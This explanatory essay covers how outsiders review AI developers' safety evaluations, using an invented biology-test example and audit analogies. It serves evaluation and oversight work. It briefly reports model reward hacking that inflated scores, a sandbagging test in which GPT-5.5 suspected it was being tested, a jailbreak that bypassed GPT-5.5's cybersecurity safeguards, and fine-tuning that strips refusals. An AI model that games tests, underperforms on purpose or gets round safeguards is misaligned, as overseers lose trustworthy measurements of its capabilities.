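# External reviews of AI developers' evaluation processes: what they cover and how much assurance they give

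## What is an external review of an evaluation process?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them before release. Some of these tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others check for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several tests for misalignment, including whether an AI agent gets round an explicit denial of permission and whether it conceals an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. The developer uses the results to decide whether to train the model further, whether to release it, and what safeguards to add.

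In an external review of an evaluation process, a person or organisation outside the AI developer examines the developer's testing. The reviewer asks whether the developer tested competently and whether the results support its conclusion.

### Testing a model and reviewing the tests

The phrase "third-party assessment" covers both this kind of review and direct testing of the model by an outsider. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did direct testing for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces as it reasons towards an answer. METR then began running its own suite of software tasks on the model.

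According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the nonprofit research lab Transluce will spend six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, examining the company's own alignment evaluations. They want to know how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents Transluce alongside three other "embedded assessors", but only Transluce has OpenAI's evaluations as its main subject. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest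 reinforcement learning run.

An outsider who tests a model may find a dangerous capability and still not know whether the developer's tests would have found it. Similarly, a reviewer of those tests may conclude that a deception test is badly built without learning how often the model deceives. In practice the two activities overlap, since METR also received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about key claims, and Transluce may run some of its own evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an "evaluation", which is a particular test or measurement, from an "assessment", which is a broader judgment about whether evidence supports a claim and can draw on documents and interviews as well as test data. A review of an evaluation process is an assessment in this sense, and the reviewer may complete it without running any evaluations.

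### An invented example, and the eight stages

Suppose a developer has a biology test of 200 questions about laboratory work. It has decided in advance that a model which answers 50% of them correctly needs extra safeguards. Its new model answers 92 correctly, which is 46%. The developer concludes that the extra safeguards are not needed and releases the model. To get that far, it went through eight stages:

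1. *Threat model.* The developer decides what harm it is worried about and who might cause it. Here it has in mind a person without laboratory training who wants to make a biological weapon and cannot manage the practical work alone.
2. *Threshold.* It sets the level at which it will act, in this case a score of 50%.
3. *Task design.* Specialists write 200 questions that stand in for the practical work.
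4. *Elicitation.* Staff try to bring out the most the model can do, by means of prompts, tools or fine-tuning (a further round of training for a narrow purpose). They may use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides what the model knows.
5. *Test runs.* The model answers the questions under chosen settings, with a fixed number of attempts and a limit on computing.
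6. *Scoring.* Graders, human or automated, mark the answers against a key and arrive at 92 out of 200.
7. *Interpretation.* Analysts turn the 46% into a claim about the world, namely that the model would not give the untrained person substantial help.
8. *Decision.* Managers act on the claim and release the model without the extra safeguards.

A real developer may repeat this sequence. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alignment evaluations fit the scheme slightly less closely than the biology test does. OpenAI compares their results across model generations to spot regressions, which does not require a fixed pass mark.

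The 46% depends on the developer's choices as well as the model's abilities. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that it was still improving at the highest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a much weaker result for the same system. Each of the eight stages involves choices like this one, and a reviewer has to examine them.

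### Why the score matters

The developer in the example is working under a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. The process usually has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers. The developer first assesses whether the model's capabilities cross a threshold. If they do, the developer must apply safeguards, test whether they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

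At 46%, the second stage doesn't begin, so the developer need not build the safeguards, test them or defend a judgment about the remaining risk. With eight more correct answers, the developer would have had to do all three, although a model that answers 100 questions correctly is probably not much more dangerous than one that answers 92. A small error in the testing can therefore have a large effect on what the developer does.

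OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, which reports on their testing, shows how a framework is applied. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models meet its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI placed Astra at High and Sol below High. A reader who wants to know how close Sol came to High, or whether a different test would have placed it there, has to ask about the evaluation process.

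### Kinds of outside assessment

The Forum sorts outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Its report describes practices that member companies use or are considering. It does not set a standard or cover wider auditing or regulatory compliance.

In confirmation, the outside assessor examines the developer's own work, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three ways to do so. Replication means running the evaluation again to see whether it gives the same result. It can expose mistakes in the original runs, or a score that changes greatly with small changes in the prompt, but the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the procedure, which developers often find hard to provide. The Forum considers replication most useful for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, as 46% is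 to a threshold of 50%. In a methodology review, the assessor studies the design without rerunning the evaluation: whether the tasks measure the capability in question, what they leave out, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. The Forum recommends doing this early, while the developer can still change the design, but acknowledges that it cannot catch errors that emerge only during testing. A holistic review covers the whole argument from test results to a conclusion about safety. The assessor looks for unstated assumptions and errors in reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

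In robustness work, the outsider tests the same safety claim with different methods from the developer's, either by designing new evaluations or by attacking the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, the outsider contributes expertise or labour to the developer's internal assessment. Supplementation is hard to combine with confirmation, because a biosecurity specialist who helped to write the 200 questions is badly placed to judge them afterwards.

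OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also lists three forms of assessment, but only one, methodology review, shares a name with anything in the Forum's scheme.

| Forum's category | What the outsider would do in the biology example | Nearest form at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Run the same 200 questions again and compare the score with 46% | None named |
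| Confirmation by methodology review | Judge whether the questions measure help with a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology | Methodology review |
| Confirmation by holistic review | Judge whether the evidence justifies release without extra safeguards | Methodology review, in part |
| Robustness | Test the same model with other tasks and methods | Independent evaluation |
| Supplementation | Give the developer expert judgment for its own assessment | Subject-matter expert probing |

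The match in the last row is rough. In expert probing, specialists test the model on their own scenarios and report through structured surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists attempt complete biology scenarios with a version of the model that answers any request. The panel scored how much the model would help an expert and a novice. The experts used their own scenarios, as in robustness work, but OpenAI used the scores in its assessment. OpenAI also treats red teaming, which means attacking safeguards to find their weak points, as separate from its three forms, whereas the Forum counts it under robustness.

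OpenAI's main example of a methodology review concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI fine-tuned the model itself to see whether a malicious user could bring it to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. It then asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, on the ground that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do so. Over several weeks OpenAI shared records of the evaluation runs and details of the method, and collected recommendations. It says it changed the final fine-tuning process in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The assessors saw results as well as plans, so the review went somewhat beyond the study of design that the Forum has in mind, but they did not replicate the work.

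### Developer, reviewer and reader

A review involves three parties who want different things from it: the developer, the reviewer, and the reader who relies on what the reviewer reports.

A developer invites outside reviewers because it wants to find its blind spots and have others believe its safety claims. OpenAI gives both reasons. The developer may also be fulfilling a commitment, since OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. It also wants to protect its secrets. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR opened its account of GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required approval of the post.

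Reviewers want evidence, enough time to study it, and freedom to report what they find, but developers have most of the bargaining power over all three. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, 20 business days or more are often necessary. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four embedded assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,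 and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Payment also complicates the reviewer's position. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of the result, but some decline. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The readers of an external review may include users, policymakers, investors and insurers (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). They want to know whether they can rely on the developer's claim, but they cannot check it themselves because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They also cannot easily tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding, and they usually have no say in the terms of the review, which the developer and the reviewer settle between themselves. For these reasons, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit report state its scope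 and level of assurance along with its conclusions and reasoning.

### Four choices that define a review

Two reviews of the same developer can differ so much that a favourable result from one is no evidence that the other would be favourable. Four choices account for most of the difference.

The subject of the review may be the biology test alone, all of the developer's biology evaluations, or how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about a whole organisation after examining one component. Transluce will examine selected alignment evaluations, so even a very favourable finding would provide no information about the quality of OpenAI's biology tests.

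A review may cover design or performance. In the biology example, a reviewer of the design reads the test plan and the marking key. A reviewer of performance also needs the 200 answers, the marks and the records of the runs, because the graders may not have followed the key. Transluce will have some material of this kind, including many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

The level of assurance is how much confidence the reviewer offers, and it depends on how much the reviewer verified and how much it took on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for frontier developers.

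The remaining choice is what the reviewer publishes, which the developer usually influences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems they find before publication. In the pilot, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. In the public version, Transluce may disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

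## What should the reviewer examine?

A reviewer of the biology test could go through its eight stages in order and, at each one, ask for records that would expose a particular fault. The score alone is not much use, since a sound test and a faulty one can both produce 46%.

| Stage | Question to ask | Evidence to request | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Whom does the developer fear, and what stops that person now? | The written threat model and the specialists' comments on it | The tests cover a harm that is easy to measure and miss a more serious one |
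| Threshold | Did the developer fix 50% before it saw any results? | Dated versions of the test plan and safety framework | The developer chose or moved the threshold to suit the score |
| Task design | Would a model that fails these tasks also fail to help the attacker? | The full question set, with scores from human experts and novices | The questions measure textbook knowledge, or are too easy or too hard to separate safe models from dangerous ones |
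| Elicitation | Would better tools or a larger budget have raised the score? | Prompts, tools, token limits, and scores at several budgets | The score understates what the model can do |
| Test runs | Is the tested model the one that customers will use? | Version numbers, settings and run logs, set against the release configuration | The developer tested an earlier or differently configured model |
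| Scoring | How did the graders count refusals and cheating? | Transcripts, the marking key, and a sample for the reviewer to mark again | Refusals counted as inability, or shortcuts counted as skill |
| Interpretation | Which results did the developer leave out? | A log of every run, abandoned ones included | The developer relied on the reassuring results and ignored the rest |
| Decision | Who could overrule the result, and did anyone do so? | Decision records, written dissents, and the dates of results and release | Managers ignored the result, or released the model before anyone could study it |

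Developers publish only part of this evidence. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the public reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria, but the comparison counts 23 because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated graders.

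Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by one or more of the three reports, and 8 of those were met in full by at least one. No report met the other seven. These totals combine the best results from all three reports. No single test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of the 23 criteria even in part, and none in Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of the 19 that applied. No report contained an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

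A gap in a report does not prove a gap in the testing, because the developer may have done the work without reporting it. The comparison also covers only three reports from early 2025, and it suggests that reporting has become more detailed over time. But the companies chosen were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably did worse that spring. Where a developer withholds elicitation details for security or commercial reasons, the comparison suggests that the developer give the full account to an independent third party, who can then attest publicly that the work followed best practice.

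### Thresholds and tasks

A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the model's score can always set it above that score. If the model in the biology example had scored 52%, someone could have argued for a threshold of 55%. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, recommends that evaluators decide before running a test which results would cause concern. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers record their questions, measures and success criteria in advance.

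According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" of this kind in 2025 but used them internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how the tests would combine into an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues don't demand binding cut-offs, and they accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole and to revise its interpretation as it learns more. A changed threshold therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but the reviewer should find out when and why it changed.

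It is harder to judge from documents whether the tasks match the threat. For cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches for a hidden string in a vulnerable system, test an attacker's skills or only puzzle-solving. Difficulty also matters, because a test can be so easy that it gives no warning or so hard that it misses a danger that already exists.

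The format of a test can hide a change in capability. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. A reviewer could still have asked whether the easier version could distinguish the two models.

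Some evaluation questions are faulty. OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts, missing files and unfair scoring rules as problems common enough to check for routinely.

### Elicitation

How hard the developer should have pushed the model in testing depends on what the developer wants to claim, and OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim. For a claim about what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. For a claim that one model outperforms another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. They should also settle on the harness in advance. The harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry. For a claim that safeguards work, they should test them with the strongest attack the relevant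 adversary could manage.

A reviewer can use these distinctions to spot a harness that doesn't fit the developer's claim. In the biology example, the developer claims that its model would not give an untrained person much help. This is a claim about capability, so a plain harness chosen to keep the score comparable with last year's would not support it. Such a harness can understate what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant context as a run gets longer, so an evaluator without compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI also says that evaluators should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the highest budget.

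OpenAI also recommends looking at the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. If attempts are independent, the expected cost is the price of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 an attempt costs an attacker $200 per success on average. A 5% success rate is therefore not reassuring if the attacker can afford that amount and can recognise a success.

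Tests of safeguards can go wrong in a similar way. The UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Its testers then built a custom harness that reused the attack throughout a long interaction. A developer that had tried only simple prompts could have claimed resistance only to simple prompts. OpenAI adds that a test with an unrealistic budget can also make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

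The playbook comes from OpenAI, whose own evaluations are open to the same criticisms. Still, one reason to take its advice on elicitation seriously is that the advice mostly makes a developer's task harder. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is a large gap. The playbook is therefore less useful for reviewing deception tests, as in Transluce's pilot, than for reviewing biology tests.

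### The tested model and its marks

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the evaluated system, including its configuration, matches the deployed one. Capability tests do not always need an exact match and may use a version that does not refuse requests, but safeguard tests need the version that customers will get. The reviewer should therefore establish which version the developer tested for each claim, and whether later training could have made the results out of date.

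The scoring method can determine whether a result falls above or below a threshold. Suppose the model in the biology example refused 20 of the 200 questions and the graders marked every refusal wrong. Of the 180 questions it attempted, it answered 92 correctly, or 51%, which is above the threshold. But leaving out the refusals could also bias the score, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the others. Rerunning the test on a version of the model that does not refuse would be better.

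Cheating inflates scores. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning that it could, with a given reliability, complete tasks that take a person that long. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of these successes by reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Contamination also inflates scores. It occurs when the questions or answers appeared in the training data or the model can look them up during the test.

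Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, lowers evaluation scores. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for it by suggesting to the model that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway. Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found none in the comparison condition. A reviewer who sees this reasoning has to consider whether the model answered correctly because it suspected a test. The scores alone would have given no reason to doubt the result.

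### Omitted results and overruled ones

Leaving out a comparison can mislead readers as much as leaving out a score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not how worrying its capabilities were. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Public sources were enough to supply the missing comparison, but a reviewer needs the developer's own logs to find abandoned runs or unfavourable tests.

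At the decision stage, the reviewer examines people and procedures more than data. Two STREAM criteria apply here: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had notable disagreements about them. Decision records should show who had authority to release the model and whether anyone objected.

Records will not capture everything. A reviewer who sees only the signed approval might never learn that the head of biology testing had argued against it. Staff may not speak freely either. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that employees may censor themselves for fear of retaliation, or because everyone gains financially from a release. They suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews.

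### Where the review stops

Even a careful examination of all eight stages covers only the evaluations within the review's scope. That scope is limited in several ways, and readers need to know each of them.

One limit on a review is the range of risks it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They judge that leading developers' policies fully cover only information security. A review can be much narrower than these four categories. In May 2026, for example, METR published a review of a single section, on automated research and development, of an Anthropic risk report. Bogen describes a spectrum from openly exploring possible harms to measuring one harm against one benchmark. Specific inquiries are better at prompting action,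 but only broad ones are likely to find a harm that nobody had listed.

Developers use some of their most capable systems internally before release, or without ever releasing them, so a review limited to public products would miss those systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the work involved access to the most capable internal models at all four companies.

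METR also specified the period its assessment covered, 16 February to 16 March 2026, and lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. Without dates, a reader might apply a finding about February's models to the ones in use in October. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that a conclusion lapse automatically once the conditions behind it change.

Finally, a review may cover a model, a system or an organisation. The model is the trained network. The system includes the model and everything around it, such as filters, tools and instructions. The organisation also includes the people, the procedures, the computing hardware and all the other systems the company runs.

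### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part. The examples here extend the invented biology case.

They call the first *portfolio blindness*. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions and versions adapted for particular customers, and the reviewer may see only the most visible or best-behaved. Suppose the reviewer confirms that the public model scores 46%, while a pharmaceutical company has a version with extra training in biology that scores 60%. The reviewer's finding is correct for the public model, but it doesn't apply to all of the developer's models.

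*Configuration drift* is a change in the system after the review, or a difference between the test setup and the product. The developer might connect the unchanged model to a database of laboratory protocols a month after the review. The 46% figure would then apply only to the earlier system.

In *non-compositional safety and security*, parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model might refuse to plan a weapon in a single conversation, yet an automated agent could split the plan into forty harmless-looking requests and assemble the answers. A reviewer who looked only at the model could miss this danger. The reviewer could also overestimate the risk, because strong controls may keep it low even if the model has alarming capabilities.

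*Boundary mismatch* concerns security. A developer may protect its public service well but its stored model poorly. If a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the filters on the public service no longer matter. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the most important unit of analysis. They accept narrower audits if the report lists the assumptions under which its findings would represent the whole company. Their argument is convincing as a warning about what readers may infer from a narrow audit, but less so as a practical instruction. There is still no standard method for combining findings about models, hardware and governance into one assessment of a company's risk, and they call for research on how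 to do this. Until someone develops one, a narrow review with clear limits may be more reliable than a broad one that depends on the reviewer's overall impression.

### Judging against what?

Once the scope is settled, the reviewer needs criteria for judging the evaluation. The main candidates are the developer's own policy, an outside standard and best practice. The same evaluation can pass under one and fail under another.

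Suppose the developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on an evaluation. The model scored 46%, so the developer followed its policy. An outside standard might also require a comparison with human experts, which the developer never made, so the evaluation would not meet that standard. A biosecurity specialist who judges by best practice might object to the threshold itself, because a model that scores 30% could already help an untrained person. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about whether the developer followed its own policy, the second is about whether it met a requirement that others can also apply, and the third is about whether its approach is good enough for the risk.

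Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance reviews, which compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk. A company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review. Compliance is still worth checking, since outsiders often cannot tell whether a company does what it has promised.

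Vague promises make even that difficult. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. No conduct could breach a sentence like that. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for a reviewer to proceed:

- Grade each commitment as written. This is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow, but the grades depend heavily on interpretation.
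- Translate the commitments into controls, which are specific measures to check. For a promise to keep a safety argument accurate after release, the controls might include two named monitors and a quarterly review of the threat model. The reviewer tests a random set of them.
- Rate how mature each process is, on a scale from reactive to optimised. Homewood and colleagues consider this costly and probably more than a compliance review needs.

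With outside standards, a reviewer need not rely on the developer's wording, but few such standards exist. STREAM is one, although it covers only the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks, and a developer could report a poor test perfectly. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to apply. For now, a reviewer who judges by best practice must largely decide what best practice is. The reviewer should write down the criteria before examining the evidence, for the same reason that a developer should set its threshold in advance.

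### Narrow and wide compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues set out three packages that a company could adopt or mix. They sort the information a reviewer uses into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes process documents and internal reports. Operational information comes from watching the work and talking to staff. Technical information covers system logs, the models and evaluation results.

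| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Criteria | The safety framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
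| Public disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to non-compliance | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until a few key areas comply | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Firms are paired because few have all the skills a review needs. Accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR have the technical knowledge but, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. The choice of reviewer also depends on what information the company offers. A company that offers only structural information gains little by hiring an evaluation firm, because the firm would have nothing technical to examine.

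For a review of an evaluation process, the row on information matters most. Homewood and colleagues class evaluation results as technical information, so only the comprehensive package gives the reviewer results that the developer hasn't published. Under the minimalist package, a reviewer could confirm that the company has a committee responsible for biology testing without seeing an answer to any of the 200 questions. Homewood and colleagues think either of the two smaller packages is within reach for a leading developer's first review. That may be right for checking governance, but neither package would let a reviewer work through the scoring or test-run rows of the stage-by-stage table.

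### Who decides the scope?

At present, the developer usually chooses among these options. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, that a targeted check may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that assessors should receive only the information they need. OpenAI, for example, chose to have assessors review its fine-tuning of gpt-oss without repeating it.

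Some evidence supports the security argument. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data from the bank Capital One. Reviews also take time from managers, lawyers and engineers, and an open-ended review could take a lot of it.

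Bogen, by contrast, treats control over the scope as part of independence. If the developer decides which systems the reviewer may examine, which questions to allow and what to disclose, the review offers less assurance, however honest the reviewer is. Brundage and colleagues add that important problems often become apparent only once the work is under way, so they want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry when they find something. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally meet its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined.

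Letting the developer choose what the reviewer examines can also bias the review. The developer knows better than anyone which of its evaluations are weak, and it can leave those out without lying. It cannot easily resolve this concern itself, because the knowledge it uses to focus a review also lets it steer the reviewer away from weak evaluations.

The security argument applies more to how a reviewer sees sensitive material than to which questions the reviewer may ask. Homewood and colleagues list ways to reduce the risk, including reading rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and access limited by role. These measures take time and do not remove the risk, so a developer can reasonably refuse some requests. A developer with ten biology evaluations has less reason to choose which ones the reviewer studies, since studying three picked at random by the reviewer requires no more access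 than studying three chosen by the company.

How much freedom the reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. A developer that wants help fixing one test can set a narrow question and get a useful answer, and Bogen accepts that specific inquiries with little independence can still produce good findings. When outsiders will rely on the result, the reviewer should at least choose the sample and be free to follow up on what they find. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to list every exclusion and the reason for it, so that readers can tell whether the reviewer had no time to study an evaluation or the developer refused to show it.

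## Does a review of the design show that the evaluations work?

A review of the design can show that a test is worth running, but not that anyone ran it properly, and it gives only partial evidence that the scores mean what the developer takes them to mean. Suppose the plan for the biology test requires two biologists to mark every answer separately and a third to settle disagreements. A reviewer may rightly approve of that plan, but the developer may never have hired the third biologist, or one of the other two may have stopped marking after a week. Even if the marking followed the plan, the questions may have had little to do with making a weapon.

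Four claims about the test can therefore be true or false separately:

| Claim | In the biology test | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable design | The marking procedure would give accurate scores if staff followed it | The plan has no rule for refusals |
| Implementation | The developer put the procedure in place | Nobody holds the post of third marker |
| Operating effectiveness | Staff followed the procedure consistently over a stated period | For two weeks in March, one biologist marked alone |
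| Validity | A score of 46% is good evidence that the model would not help an untrained person much | Untrained people succeed at the practical work with help from a model that scored 46% |

A developer that has followed its plan for a year has a consistent set of scores. Readers usually care most about whether those scores are good evidence about weapons, which consistency alone does not establish.

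### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Accountants already separate design, implementation and operating effectiveness in SOC 2, a standard for examining companies that provide services such as cloud storage to other businesses. Customers cannot inspect such a company's computers, so an auditor examines its controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy and issues one of two types of report.

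A SOC Type 1 report applies to a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on management's description of the system and on whether the controls are suitably designed, according to AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports*. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* adds that the report also covers whether the controls have been implemented. A Type 2 report covers a period, which Wolf & Company puts at 6 to 18 months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively.

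Suppose a storage company promises that former employees cannot open customers' files. Its control is a rule that managers must close each person's account on the day they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor reads the rule and confirms that, on 30 June, the company has a working procedure for closing accounts. For a Type 2 report, the auditor takes a sample of the people who left during the year and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts were closed. An account that stayed open for three weeks would be a deviation. A Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and their results, so customers can see how the auditor checked for deviations. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, gives an example in its *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023).

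The same division would work for an AI developer's evaluations. In something like a Type 1 examination, a reviewer would read the biology test plan and confirm that the questions, the markers and the non-refusing version of the model existed on a given date. In something like a Type 2 examination, the reviewer would check a sample of the developer's biology evaluations from January to June to see whether staff tested the right version of the model, applied the marking key, logged the abandoned runs and reported before the release decision. Developers often replace a model within months, so a six-month period would usually cover several models. The reviewer would be examining whether the company tests reliably, which is more useful for a reader to know than whether it tested one model correctly.

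### Why validity is different

SOC 2 has no close counterpart to the claim that an evaluation is valid. A SOC 2 auditor assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a witness's written statement on the US Department of Labor's website. Those commitments mostly concern the company's own systems, so the auditor can check directly, for example, whether a former employee's account is still open.

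A developer that claims its model would not give an untrained person much help with a weapon is predicting what strangers would be able to do in a laboratory. No records can confirm this, and testing it directly would be too dangerous. The developer has to infer it from a substitute, such as the model's answers to 200 questions about laboratory work, and the inference may be wrong even if every control on the evaluation process worked perfectly.

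SOC 2 auditors make one similar judgment when they decide whether a control's design is suitable. They have to ask whether the control would achieve its purpose, for example whether closing accounts promptly would keep former employees out. But people have decades of experience with accounts and passwords, and much less experience connecting a model's score on a troubleshooting test with what its users go on to do. An auditor who is good at checking controls therefore needs a specialist in the risk to judge that connection.

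### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI invited outside comments on its worst-case testing of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, and this design review is well documented. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a budget of perhaps millions of dollars for computing time, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

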